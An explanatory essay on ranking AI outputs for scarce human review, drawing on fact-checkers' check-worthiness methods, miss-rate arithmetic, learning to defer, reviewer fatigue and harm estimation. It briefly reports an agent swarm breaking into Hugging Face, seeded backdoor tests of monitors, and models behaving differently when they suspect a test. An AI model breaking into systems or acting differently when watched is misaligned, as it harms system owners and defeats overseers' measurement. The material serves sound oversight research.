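# Check-worthiness ranking as a model for deciding which AI outputs humans review

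## Scarce human review and the ranking of claims

Fact-checking organisations use check-worthiness ranking to decide which public claims to investigate. Software scans news reports, broadcasts, parliamentary records and social media posts, scores each claim by how much it deserves a checker's time, and lists the highest scores first. Staff then work down the list as far as time allows. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) similarly have systems that produce far more text, code and activity than staff can read, and they also use software to select the small part that a person will see.

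Software from Full Fact, a British charity that checks claims and licenses its tools to other fact-checkers, processes about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, according to Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025). That total covers more than 40 organisations in 30 countries. Full Fact itself published just over 640 fact checks in all of 2025. That count leaves out the other organisations' checks, but including them would not plausibly bring the two figures close together. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) reports that a typical check takes several hours or days. At Full Fact, a person writes every check and at least two senior colleagues review it, according to the charity's *How we use AI in our editorial work*.

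The corresponding estimate for AI is that people review less than 0.01% of what agents do inside the leading companies. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own. The estimate appears in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inferred it from partial disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic.

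Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for them to check unaided. Size alone was an obstacle in August 2026, when METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated how a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that the small METR team had to give most of the reading to other AI systems, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Ranking helps with size but does little for difficulty, because putting work at the top of a list does not make it easier for a reviewer to understand.

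### From a sentence to a verdict

Suppose a minister says on the radio that hospital waiting lists have halved in two years. Software transcribes the broadcast, splits the transcript into sentences and picks out the ones that contain a claim. It scores those claims for check-worthiness and ranks them. A matching step then compares the minister's claim with earlier fact checks, because public figures repeat themselves and checking the same statement twice would waste effort. If nobody has checked the claim before, a fact-checker gathers the official statistics, the definition of a waiting list they use, and the minister's own source. The last stage is a verdict with an explanation that readers can follow.

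Researchers divide this pipeline into slightly different stages. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) lists claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification, with no separate stage for ranking. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) puts prioritisation straight after claim extraction, and mentions that some systems rank by harmfulness or "attention-worthiness" instead. *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) treats matching as part of claim detection.

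These differences matter less than the fact that selection comes early in the process. If a claim is wrongly ranked below the cutoff, it reaches nobody who could gather evidence on it, so the later stages cannot correct the mistake. Full Fact has a partial safeguard, which covers repeated claims but not new ones. Its matching tool compares all the media the organisation monitors with claims it has recently checked, so it should be able to find a repeat that the ranking would have missed.

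Scoring claims in this way goes back to ClaimBuster, a system on which Hassan and colleagues published their first papers in 2015. Professional fact-checkers later used it through the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre in the United States. ClaimBuster sorts sentences into three classes: non-factual sentences, unimportant factual claims, and factual claims worth checking. Many later systems rank claims by score, as Nakov and colleagues describe, and the fact-checker decides how far down the list to read.

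### Factual, worth checking, false

People who discuss automated fact-checking often treat three questions about a sentence as one: whether it makes a factual claim, whether that claim is worth checking, and whether it is false.

"We need leaders with courage" makes no factual claim. "The economy will grow next year" is phrased as one, but nobody can check it yet. Full Fact defines a claim as the checkable part of a sentence, so it filters out predictions. "I was born in Leeds" is factual and easy to check, but in most circumstances nobody would benefit from the result. The minister's sentence about waiting lists is worth checking because it is factual and matters to a great many people. It could still be true or false, and finding out requires hospital statistics, because the wording gives little indication of what they show.

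Check-worthiness is about whether a claim merits a fact-checker's time, not whether it is true. A claim can deserve a check and turn out to be true, and the time spent confirming it is not wasted. Other claims, such as a lie about the size of a fish, are false but not worth an hour of checking. Full Fact's software estimates how likely a claim is to be worth investigating, and Full Fact wrote in early 2025 that it never asks a model "Is this claim true?" Research on automation has not always been so careful about what a verdict requires. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from automated tools, cites an analysis in which only 31% of papers that set out to automate the fact-checking process included any method for retrieving evidence.

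It is hard to judge which claims are worth checking. According to Nakov and colleagues, fact-checkers weigh the harm a misleading claim could do, for example to health or an election, against the effort of checking it, which is sometimes wasted because a government does not publish the relevant statistics. Popularity is easy to measure but is a poor substitute for this judgement, since breaking news is often both popular and accurate. Past decisions are also a poor guide, because fact-checkers lack the time to check many deserving claims, and a model trained on those decisions would treat the unchecked claims as undeserving. Augenstein's *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021) calls the importance of a claim subjective and notes that the interests of a particular field skew the choice. Any figure for how many check-worthy claims a system finds therefore depends on someone's judgement of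 which claims are check-worthy.

The same separation is useful for AI outputs. Suppose an agent rewrites the part of a program that handles passwords. A reviewer may or may not be able to judge the change from the records available, but it probably deserves review because a fault there would be serious. The review is meant to establish whether there is one. Anthropic already has its model Claude rate its own conversations and give each "a priority score for human review", as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*.

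### One example with numbers

In AI companies, the first reader of an AI system's outputs or actions is usually a monitor, another AI system that flags some of them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes this use of language models as common. Escalation means passing an item from an automated stage like this to a person. The ranker is the model or rule that scores items and orders them for human review, and a monitor that gives scores can serve as one.

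Suppose that 100 of 100,000 outputs deserve action and people can review only 1,000. The ranker places 80 of the 100 in its top 1,000. Reviewers read those 1,000 outputs and catch 60 of the 80, or 75%. For simplicity, this example treats "deserves review" and "deserves action" as the same, although in practice some outputs deserve review but prove harmless.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
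|---|---|---|
| Review budget | The number of items people can examine properly in a given period | 1,000 |
| Base rate | The share of all items that deserve review | 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Recall | The share of items deserving review that the ranker puts in front of a person | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% |
| Precision | The share of items put in front of a person that deserved it | 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8% |
| Ranker miss rate (for claims, the missed-claim rate) | One minus recall | 20% |
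| Reviewer miss rate | Of the items deserving action that a reviewer sees, the share that the reviewer wrongly passes | 20 ÷ 80 = 25% |
| End-to-end miss rate | The share of items deserving action that ranker and reviewer together fail to catch | 40 ÷ 100 = 40% |

The general formula is

end-to-end miss rate = 1 − recall × (1 − reviewer miss rate)

which here gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.4. The 40 lost outputs fall into two equal groups. No person ever opened 20 of them; a person read the other 20 and let them through.

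Without a ranker, reviewers would see a random 1,000 of the 100,000 outputs. About one of those would deserve action, and the end-to-end miss rate would exceed 99%. The ranker improves on chance by a factor of 80. Its precision is 8%, and no ranker that fills a budget of 1,000 could exceed 10%, because only 100 outputs deserve action. Reviewers here read 920 sound outputs to see 80 bad ones, and when the base rate is this low, they will spend most of their time on harmless material even if the ranker is excellent.

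The formula also shows the limit of improving only the ranker or only the reviewers. Even with flawless reviewers, the system would miss 20% of the bad outputs, and with a flawless ranker it would miss 25%. Halving the ranker miss rate from 20% to 10% lowers the end-to-end miss rate to 32.5%, while halving the reviewer miss rate from 25% to 12.5% lowers it to 30%. With these numbers, the same proportional improvement helps slightly more in reviewing than in ranking. The calculation assumes that one rate can change without affecting the other, which may not hold. A ranker that finds subtler faults will give reviewers harder cases, so the reviewer miss rate could rise.

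The reviewer miss rate is likely to be well above zero. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that long use of automated systems wears down the skills an overseer needs. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's signal more weight than the evidence warrants. It can lead to two kinds of error. Suppose the monitor highlights suspicious passages in each output. A reviewer who overlooks a fault because the monitor left that passage unmarked makes an omission error. A reviewer who accepts the monitor's note that an output is safe, although the text plainly contradicts it, makes a commission error. Both add to the reviewer miss rate. The 20 outputs that nobody opened are separate, since reviewers could not have caught them however careful they were.

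In the example, we know how many outputs are bad, but no company has this information about its own. A real review team would see only the 60 it caught, and its records would look the same whether those were all the bad outputs or a tenth of them.

One remedy is a random audit, in which people review a random sample of the items the ranker left out to estimate what it missed. When bad outputs are rare, this takes a lot of reading. In the example, 20 bad outputs remain among 99,000 unread ones, and an audit of 1,000 of these would find none of the 20 about four times in five. The other remedy is to seed the stream with known problems and test whether the system catches them. Pistillo and colleagues propose using seeded items to measure the end-to-end miss rate, which is the share of planted flaws (a code change with a hidden backdoor, for instance) that get past both the AI monitors and the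 human reviewers. They cite airport security in the United States, where the authorities project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds and count how many the screeners spot. Seeding works even when real flaws are rare, because the tester chooses how many to plant. However, it measures detection only of the planted flaws, and real ones may be harder to spot. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate real-world detection, since both human reviewers and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

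## What a ranking should maximise when reviews are limited

If the purpose of reviewing is to reduce harm, a team that can review only 1,000 outputs should rank them by how much harm each review is expected to prevent. Recall and precision are not enough for this because they count every bad output equally. A fault in login code can do more damage than a hundred badly laid-out reports, and reviewers will miss some faults however high the outputs are ranked.

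### The value of one review

Take an output that goes ahead unless a reviewer stops it. Let p be the probability that it contains a problem, h the harm if that problem passes, and c the chance that a review catches and corrects the problem if there is one. Without a review, the expected harm is p × h. With a review, the problem gets through only if the reviewer misses it or cannot correct it, so the expected harm falls to p × h × (1 − c). The difference is what the review is worth:

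expected benefit of a review = p × h × c

If every review takes equally long and the team has time for k of them, it should review the k items with the highest benefit, since swapping any of them for a lower-ranked item would reduce the total benefit. The factor c is close to one minus the reviewer miss rate for the particular item, rather than the average miss rate. It is also low when a reviewer would notice the problem too late to undo it.

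Suppose item A is a weekly report that very probably has a formatting error. Item B is a change to login code that is probably fine. Item C is a long statistical analysis with an even chance of containing an error, and few reviewers could trace it.

| Item | Probability of a problem (p) | Harm if it passes (h) | Chance that review corrects it (c) | Expected harm (p × h) | Expected benefit of review (p × h × c) |
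|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| B | 0.05 | 100 | 0.6 | 5 | 3.0 |
| C | 0.5 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |

Ranking by probability alone gives the order A, C, B. Ranking by expected harm gives C, B, A, and ranking by benefit gives B, A, C. A team with time for one review would prevent 1.62 units of harm if it ranked by probability, 1.0 if it ranked by expected harm and 3.0 if it ranked by benefit.

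C comes last although it carries the most expected harm, because reviewing it would remove only a tenth of that harm. A low rank does not mean that an item is safe. If the team reviewed all three items, 11.18 of the original 16.8 units would remain, and C would account for 9 of them. C needs something other than an ordinary review, such as holding it back or having someone else repeat the analysis from scratch.

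The formula also assumes that all reviews take the same time and never do harm. If A takes ten minutes to review and B takes an hour, A yields 0.16 units of benefit a minute and B yields 0.05, so the team should divide each item's benefit by its review time and review A first. If reviewers sometimes reject sound work, the team should also subtract the harm those mistakes do from the benefit. This matters most for items like B, which are sound 95% of the time.

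B's first place is also fragile because it depends on the 5% estimate. If the true probability were below 2.7%, A would overtake B. Telling a 5% risk from a 2% risk takes many checked examples, so the top of a ranking by benefit may be close to a guess. Ranking by probability needs the same estimate, and it also treats all harms and all chances of correction as equal, which is usually a worse guess. Fact-checkers already make rough judgements of harm when they choose claims, so at least the harm term would be familiar to them.

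### Thresholds and budgets

A team can use scores to choose items for review in two ways. It can set a fixed threshold and review every item that scores above it, or set a fixed budget of k reviews and review the k highest-scoring items.

A fixed score threshold and a fixed review budget can select the same items on an ordinary day. Suppose a team sets its threshold so that 1,000 of 100,000 outputs exceed it. If 200,000 similar outputs arrive the next day, 2,000 will exceed the threshold, but reviewers can properly examine only 1,000. A budget still selects the top 1,000, so the lowest score that gets reviewed rises. On a quiet day, the threshold leaves reviewers idle, while the budget has them review lower-scoring items that hardly need it.

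The two methods select the same items when the threshold equals the benefit of reviewing the last item that fits the budget. Reviewing an item below that threshold would displace a review with at least that much benefit. The right threshold rises with the number of serious problems, so a threshold that nobody adjusts will soon be wrong.

Budgets have a practical drawback because ranking requires a batch of items. A fact-checker can rank the morning's claims at noon, but an agent that has stopped to ask permission to delete a file cannot wait until evening to find out whether its request made the top 1,000. A threshold is simpler for decisions like this, but choosing where to set it is difficult.

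A threshold based only on how harmful each kind of error is tends to be close to zero. If a missed problem is L times as harmful as a false alarm, and a person settles every escalated case correctly, it is better to escalate an output with probability p of being bad whenever p × L exceeds 1 − p, which is the same as p being above 1 ÷ (L + 1). With L at 50, that means escalating anything with more than about a 2% chance of being bad.

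Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows this happening with a monitor for coding agents. The monitor gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the others. It then lets the action run or escalates it to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand as safe (42), needing approval (52) or to be blocked (31), and assigned these costs to the monitor's decisions:

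| Correct label | Cost if the monitor lets it run | Cost if the monitor escalates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| To be blocked | 50 | 1 |

Under this table, letting one blockable action run carries a larger penalty than false alarms on all 42 safe actions combined. The policy with the lowest penalty was to escalate almost everything, and the monitor could catch every dangerous action only with a false-alarm rate of about 100%. A stronger language model helped slightly, letting a small fraction of the actions run unreviewed.

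The result depends a good deal on the set-up. Turan chose the ratio of 50 to 1 and acknowledges that a milder one would move the optimum. The actions were also deliberately hard, and two thirds of them were dangerous, whereas the base rate in the earlier example was 0.1%. The right-hand column has a more general problem. The penalty for a false alarm is 1 whether it is the first of the day or the five-hundredth, and a dangerous action counts as dealt with once it reaches a person. A table like this has no term for a reviewer who makes mistakes or runs out of time, so nothing in it limits escalation.

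### Deferring to a fallible person

Early machine-learning research on when a model should hand a case to a person also ignored how well that person would handle it. In rejection learning, the older approach, a model declines to answer when its confidence is too low, and each refusal carries a fixed penalty. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) objected in *Predict Responsibly* that the right choice also depends on who gets the case next. They describe a model that detects melanoma but is unreliable on a form without pigment. Rejection learning would pass those cases to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse at them and the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

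Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on the errors of the whole system, counting the model's error when the model decides and the person's error when it defers. Rejection learning is the special case in which the person is equally reliable on every input.

Data on real decisions was hard to get, so Madras and colleagues simulated the human decision-makers. In one test of predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, they randomly flipped 30% of the simulated person's predictions for defendants younger than average. This made the person less accurate overall than the model. The best combinations of the two still beat either alone, because the model learned to defer more on older defendants, where the person was reliable. A model trained by rejection learning could not make this distinction.

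Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the system has to learn from past cases. Minimising the number of errors directly is computationally hard, so researchers train on a substitute measure of error. Mozannar and Sontag showed that the substitute in *Predict Responsibly* does not lead to the best rule even with unlimited data, and they supplied one that does. It treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and rewards that answer on training cases where the expert was right.

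Their substitute belongs to a family that lacks a property called realizable consistency, according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025). This means that training may not find a model that would make no errors in combination with the expert, even if one is available.

The expected-benefit rule comes from the same comparison between model and person as learning to defer, with harm added. Suppose the default is to let an output pass, which is the wrong decision with probability p. If reviewers catch a bad output with probability c and never reject sound work, a review lowers the probability of a wrong decision to p × (1 − c). The benefit of the review is this reduction, p × c, multiplied by the harm h that the error would cause. Learning to defer, in its basic form, doesn't limit the number of reviews, so a reviewer who is better than the model on every item would receive every item.

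### Dividing a fixed amount of human effort

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, put the limit in from the start. They have a budget B of human effort and a pile of cases. Some of the cases, the set S, go to the machine alone, and people share their effort among the rest, the set T. The aim is to

minimise Σ g(x) over S + Σ f(x, kₓ) over T, subject to Σ kₓ ≤ B

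where g(x) is the machine's error on case x and f(x, k) is the human error after k units of effort, for instance after k doctors have looked. If all the cases in T get equal effort, there is a simple solution. Rank the cases by human error minus machine error, give the machine the top of the list and keep the bottom for people.

One study tested ways of dividing work between doctors and an algorithm, using photographs of the retina that doctors use to diagnose an eye disease caused by diabetes. Doctors alone had an error rate of about 5.5%, and the algorithm had 4% when it judged every image. Despite their higher average error rate, the doctors were more reliable than the algorithm on about 5% of the images. The best division of the work lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the gain came from giving each image to whichever side was better at it, and the rest came from using the doctors'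 freed time to have several of them look at the remaining images.

The gain depended on how well the researchers could predict errors. They got the best results when they ranked images by the true errors of the doctors and the algorithm, which they knew only because groups of doctors had discussed each test image and agreed on a diagnosis. Ranking by predicted errors helped less. Ranking by the algorithm's own uncertainty, with no model of the doctors, helped least but still beat both full automation and doctors alone. That last result is encouraging for AI companies, which have plenty of scores from their monitors but little data on which faults their reviewers miss.

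Review effort can also vary across the three items. If two reviewers' mistakes are independent, a second review of B catches 60% of what the first missed and is worth 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2. This is more than a first review of C is worth, so a team with time for three reviews should review B twice and skip C. In practice, two reviewers will often overlook the same well-hidden flaw, which makes the second review worth less.

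With several reviewers, the team must also decide who reviews which item. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, point out that choosing the best reviewer for each item separately no longer works when reviewers can take only a limited number of items. Suppose Ana would catch a problem in item 1 with probability 0.9 and in item 2 with probability 0.8, while Ben's probabilities are 0.85 and 0.2, and each has time for one item. If item 1 is assigned first, to the better reviewer, Ana takes it and Ben is left with item 2, which gives 1.1 expected catches in total. Swapping them gives 1.65.

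Their system, DeCCaF, makes these assignments jointly. One model estimates how likely each reviewer is to be right on each case. A solver then looks for the best assignment for a whole batch, such as a day's work, within each person's capacity. Batches matter because a team can't use free time weeks later to make up for an overloaded day. The system also weights errors by cost. In the main setting, a missed fraud counted about 18 times as much as wrongly rejecting an honest customer.

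The tests used a million synthetic bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, and teams of nine simulated analysts who reviewed the applications that a first model had flagged. DeCCaF reduced the total penalty for errors by 8.4% on average and did significantly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms carried the smallest penalty and the first model flagged fewer cases, it did no better than random assignment. With a penalty that small, its estimates of which analyst would be right on which case were slightly worse than chance, so it had no usable estimate of c to guide its assignments.

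Alves and colleagues raise two further problems that any review team would face. First, some versions of learning to defer let the model remain weak on the cases it is likely to defer, so it is poorly prepared to decide them when reviewers are away. Second, if the best analyst always gets the hardest cases, that analyst's measured accuracy falls, and a manager may misjudge their ability. Assigning everyone some cases at random allows a fair comparison and provides fresh data on who is good at what.

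### Reviewers who tire

All of these methods treat a reviewer's reliability as fixed. But if reviewers get worse as they work, each review leaves them slightly less able to catch the next problem. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for this effect. The simulated reviewer's accuracy rises over the first few cases, peaks and then falls along an S-shaped curve to a minimum. In one setting, accuracy starts at 70–90%, peaks at 80–100% and ends at 40–50%. Only cases sent to the reviewer add to the fatigue, and a night's rest removes it.

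FALCON decides case by case whether the machine or the person should answer, based on the case and how many cases the person has already handled. It learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions. Training uses an upper and a lower bound to keep the person's share of the work near a chosen level. A penalty on deferring to the person grows whenever the share exceeds the upper bound, and a penalty on not deferring grows whenever it drops below the lower one. The system can therefore learn to save a fresh reviewer for hard cases.

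On a standard set of images in 100 classes, FALCON averaged 74.0% accuracy across all possible splits of the work between person and machine, compared with 71.0% for the best method that assumed constant human performance. On three other image sets, it led by 0.9 to 1.5 percentage points. When the methods had trained on the right fatigue pattern, FALCON led by 0.8 points with reviewers who hardly tired and by 5.0 points with those who tired fast. All the reviewers were simulated. The experiment closest to a test on people used a published curve of radiologists reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and FALCON also led there. The model also assumes that every case is equally tiring, which its designers list as a limitation.

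Turan applies the same idea to the approval of agents' actions, with a simpler formula. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ escalations catches a dangerous action with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is perfect up to that point and then loses two percentage points with each further review. Reliability is down to 60% at a load of 45 and reaches its floor of 20% at 65.

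Dangerous actions can get through because the monitor doesn't escalate them, or because it escalates so many actions that the worn-out reviewer approves them. Turan varied the escalation threshold on the 125 labelled actions and counted the dangerous ones that got through either way. This end-to-end miss rate was always lowest when the monitor escalated fewer than all of the actions.

| Reviewer capacity | Share of actions escalated at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
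|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These figures come from a simulated reviewer. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, including its slope and floor, and describes the result as a consequence of that assumption. Turan alone labelled the actions. To see how contestable those labels were, Turan had a language model label the same actions in three personas, which were cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. The personas agreed only moderately. The pragmatic one called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45, and the majority label matched Turan's 74% of the time. How human reviewers might differ is unknown. Experiments on real reviewers give a better idea of how much people miss and when.

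The shape of the result is more believable than the percentages, but the best threshold for a capacity of 25 still sends the reviewer 80 actions, more than three times that capacity. Two thirds of the actions were dangerous, so letting one run unreviewed usually did harm, while even an exhausted reviewer in this model stops one in five. In an ordinary stream, where nearly everything is harmless, most escalations would waste attention, and the best share to escalate would probably be much lower. The count also gives an action that merely needed approval the same weight as one that should never run, so it ignores the harm term that the cost table was meant to supply.

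The order of review also matters, because under Turan's formula extra escalations do harm only if they come before a dangerous action in the queue. If the reviewer could take the actions from highest score to lowest, a low-scoring addition would come last, too late to tire the reviewer for the higher-scoring cases, and escalating everything would never be worse than stopping early. This is an argument for ranked batches over a stream of single requests wherever the work can wait.

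When a review cannot wait, its benefit should be reduced by the harm it does to later reviews. Suppose a reviewer is past capacity and loses two percentage points of reliability with each review. Ten more items are coming, each with an expected harm of 5. Reviewing item C now would add 10 × 5 × 0.02 = 1.0 in expected harm from later misses, which cancels the whole benefit of reviewing it. Turan proposes a policy of this kind for future work, in which items are escalated according to the expected benefit of review given the reviewer's remaining attention.

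### Learning where checking is needed

The benefit rule needs estimates of p, h and c, which a team starting on a new kind of output doesn't have. The team could run a pilot study first, but those reviews would come out of the same budget. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) addresses a related problem and offers a way to learn while using the review budget.

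A company wants to know the average human answer to each of many questions, such as how customers rate each of its products. An AI system predicts the answers cheaply, but it is more reliable on some questions than on others, and nobody knows which. The company corrects the AI's average with human answers, which are expensive, and has to decide how many to buy for each question.

After n human answers to a question, the variance of the corrected estimate is A ÷ n. Here A, which the paper calls rectification difficulty, is the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. It is small if people agree with one another or if the AI tracks their differences well. With an importance weight w and a cost c′ per answer for each question, the company should minimise the sum of w × A ÷ n within its budget. One more answer to a question reduces that question's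 term by about w × A ÷ n², and the best allocation makes this reduction, per unit of cost, equal across all questions. The number of answers for each question should therefore be proportional to

√(w × A ÷ c′)

This is a version of a rule the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. A question that is four times as difficult gets twice as many answers.

Since A is unknown, the algorithm estimates it while collecting answers. In the experiments, it first buys three human answers to every question and compares them with the AI's predictions to get a first estimate of each A. It then raises each estimate by a margin for uncertainty, which is larger for questions with fewer answers. Using these raised estimates, it buys the next answer for the question where another answer would reduce the error most per unit of cost. It then updates that question's estimate and repeats these steps until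 the budget runs out. Without the margin, a question that looked easy only by chance in its first three answers might get few more.

Ye and colleagues prove that this approach comes close to the ideal allocation, the one someone would choose if they knew every A from the start. With a budget of B, its extra error over the ideal shrinks in proportion to ln B ÷ B². The ideal allocation's own error shrinks only as 1 ÷ B, so the extra error is negligible by comparison when the budget is large. The proof requires bounded answers and some remaining variation on every question. It covers a version with a more cautious margin than the one in the experiments.

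In a simulation with 100 questions and 2,000 human answers, the method's expected error was 3.4% above the ideal, compared with 36.4% for an equal split. It matched the accuracy of an equal split with up to 22.7% fewer answers. On real data from a 68-question survey, where a language model had predicted individual respondents' answers, the saving was at most 4.5%. The saving grew when the researchers gave the questions unequal weights and costs. In constructed cases where importance, cost and difficulty varied together, the error was up to 40% lower than with an equal split.

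Ye and colleagues list auditing AI outputs as a possible use of the method, but its purpose differs from that of the three-item example. It spreads human checks over categories to estimate an average for each, and does not try to catch the single dangerous output. A review team could use it to estimate p, the share of bad outputs in each category, and then use those estimates in the ranking.

Suppose an agent's database changes fail 1% of the time and its text edits 20% of the time, and the monitor's scores don't help identify which ones fail. If both kinds of failure matter equally, the square-root rule gives text edits about four times as many checks, because a rate near 20% is harder to estimate precisely than one near 1%. Now suppose a failed database change does ten times the harm. An error in the estimated failure rate for database changes then also matters ten times as much, and because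 the method uses squared errors, the weight on database changes rises to 100. They then get about two and a half times as many checks as text edits.

On the survey, an equal split was more accurate than the adaptive method until the budget reached about 1,650 answers, or 24 per question, mainly because of yes-or-no questions. When the first few answers to one of these agreed, the question looked settled, and the method collected fewer answers while its estimate was still wrong. Rare failures in AI outputs would cause the same problem. With a failure rate of 1%, the first three checks find nothing wrong in 97% of cases, so a category with rare but very harmful failures would look as if it needed no more checking. A team using such a method for oversight should probably set a minimum number of checks for every category where a failure would be serious, whatever the early results.

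## How fact-checkers choose claims: interviews, labels and tools in daily use

The expected-benefit rule requires an estimate of harm. Fact-checkers estimate harm whenever they choose a claim, usually in conversation with colleagues and seldom in numbers.

### What fact-checkers say and what they pick

For *Misinformation as a harm* (2024), Sehat, Li and colleagues interviewed 23 professional fact-checkers in 15 countries about how they set priorities. All 23 said they would prioritise claims that could cause physical harm, such as a rumour that provokes a mob or a story that scares people away from a vaccine. They also gave high priority to claims that could damage society, such as false claims about an election result. An Australian editor justified checking election claims partly by the physical harm they can lead to, citing the deaths at the United States Capitol in January 2021.

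How far a claim has spread can count for or against checking it. A widely shared claim can do a lot of damage even if it does little harm to each person who believes it. But if hardly anyone has seen a claim, publishing a check may give it more publicity, so some fact-checkers hold off. Context matters too. A Ukrainian editor described a doctored picture of the boxer Mike Tyson in a T-shirt with an anti-vaccination emblem. On its own, the picture is a joke, but people who already distrust vaccines may see a celebrity who agrees with them.

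Fact-checkers also choose claims for reasons that have little to do with harm. They avoid claims that nobody can settle and put off those that would take too long, much as a review team would if it ranked items by benefit divided by review time. Some work with social media platforms that pay by the number of completed checks, so they feel pressure to write as many as possible. This pressure presumably favours easy claims. One interviewee in South Africa thought editors would love a steady supply of checks on front-page news.

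Few of the 23 fact-checkers described a fixed method for weighing all this. Teams discuss it in chat groups, and writers ask a senior colleague when they are unsure. Sehat and colleagues therefore offer a questionnaire called FABLE, after its five headings: fragmentation of society, actionability, believability, likelihood of spread and exploitativeness. Four more fact-checkers commented on a draft. Their comments help make the questions sensible but can't show that two people would score the same claim alike.

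The interviews probably overstate the agreement about harm a little, because the researchers set out to confirm that harm was a main factor and asked about it directly. They also recruited during the COVID-19 pandemic, when dangerous health claims were widespread.

In *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness*, Liu, Gwizdka and Lease (2025) built a search tool and had 16 professionals use it to look for claims in a collection of tweets about COVID-19. Models estimated how likely each tweet was to be verifiable, false, harmful or of interest to the public, and users weighted each criterion from 0 to 1 with a slider. The tool ranked tweets by multiplying each probability by its weight, squaring the results and adding them up.

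| Criterion | Average importance rating before the task (out of 5) | Average slider weight during the task (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Likely harmful | 4.81 | 0.62 |
| Likely false | 4.63 | 0.73 |
| Of interest to the public | 4.50 | 0.39 |
| Verifiable | 4.44 | 0.77 |

Participants rated verifiability lowest but then gave it the most weight. With only 16 people, the differences between the ratings were too small to mean much, and in the slider data only public interest clearly differed from the other three. That may be because nearly every tweet about a pandemic interests the public, so the slider could do little to separate them. The models were also right only 70–75% of the time, so a participant may have turned a slider down because it brought up poor results.

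Most participants first applied a basic requirement, usually that the claim could be verified. They then weighed harm and public interest together, and turned to other criteria only when these didn't settle the matter. Liu and colleagues saw a clear three-level order in eight participants, a partial one in six and none in the other two. For three participants from India, the basic requirement was harm. One of them said he would try to balance a really harmful claim with other opinions even if he could not check it directly.

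A tool that adds up scores can't represent this kind of requirement. A rumour might score 1.0 for harm and 0.1 for verifiability, while a statistic scores 0.6 on both. With both sliders at 1, the tool gives the rumour 1.01 and the statistic 0.72, so the rumour ranks first even though probably nobody can check it. Multiplying the two scores, as the expected-benefit rule does, gives 0.1 and 0.36, which puts the statistic first.

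Sehat and colleagues found no systematic method for choosing claims, but Liu and colleagues found an implicit one. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to having watched fact-checkers work as well as interviewing them. The two findings are also compatible, since a person can have steady habits in an organisation with no common rule. Two fact-checkers could each be consistent and still pick different claims from the same list.

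### Three questions about harm

Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, proposes a common rule for choosing claims. He studied 250 claims that fact-checkers had found inaccurate or misleading, and compared those that contributed to harm with similar ones that did not. Harm means an injury that others could verify, such as illness, violence or damage to a business. A false belief or a moment of anger does not count on its own. A claim qualifies only if there is evidence that claims of its type have caused such harm before, and if it also passes a three-question test about the present case.

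One of his examples is "Pizzagate", a false story from 2016 that powerful people were exploiting children in the cellar of a pizza restaurant in Washington.

The first test in the model is whether believing the claim would give people a substantively false understanding of events. Believing Pizzagate would, because the crime it describes never happened. A news report that names the wrong type of aircraft in a crash counts as harmless, because readers still learn correctly that a plane crashed and how many people died.

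The next question is whether enough people believe the claim to cause a particular harm. The number depends on the harm. Thousands must join a boycott before it hurts a large company, but one believer is enough for an attack on a restaurant, and Pizzagate had many thousands. The last question is whether the believers have the means and the motive to act. At least one Pizzagate believer had both, a gunman who attacked the restaurant and later received a four-year prison sentence.

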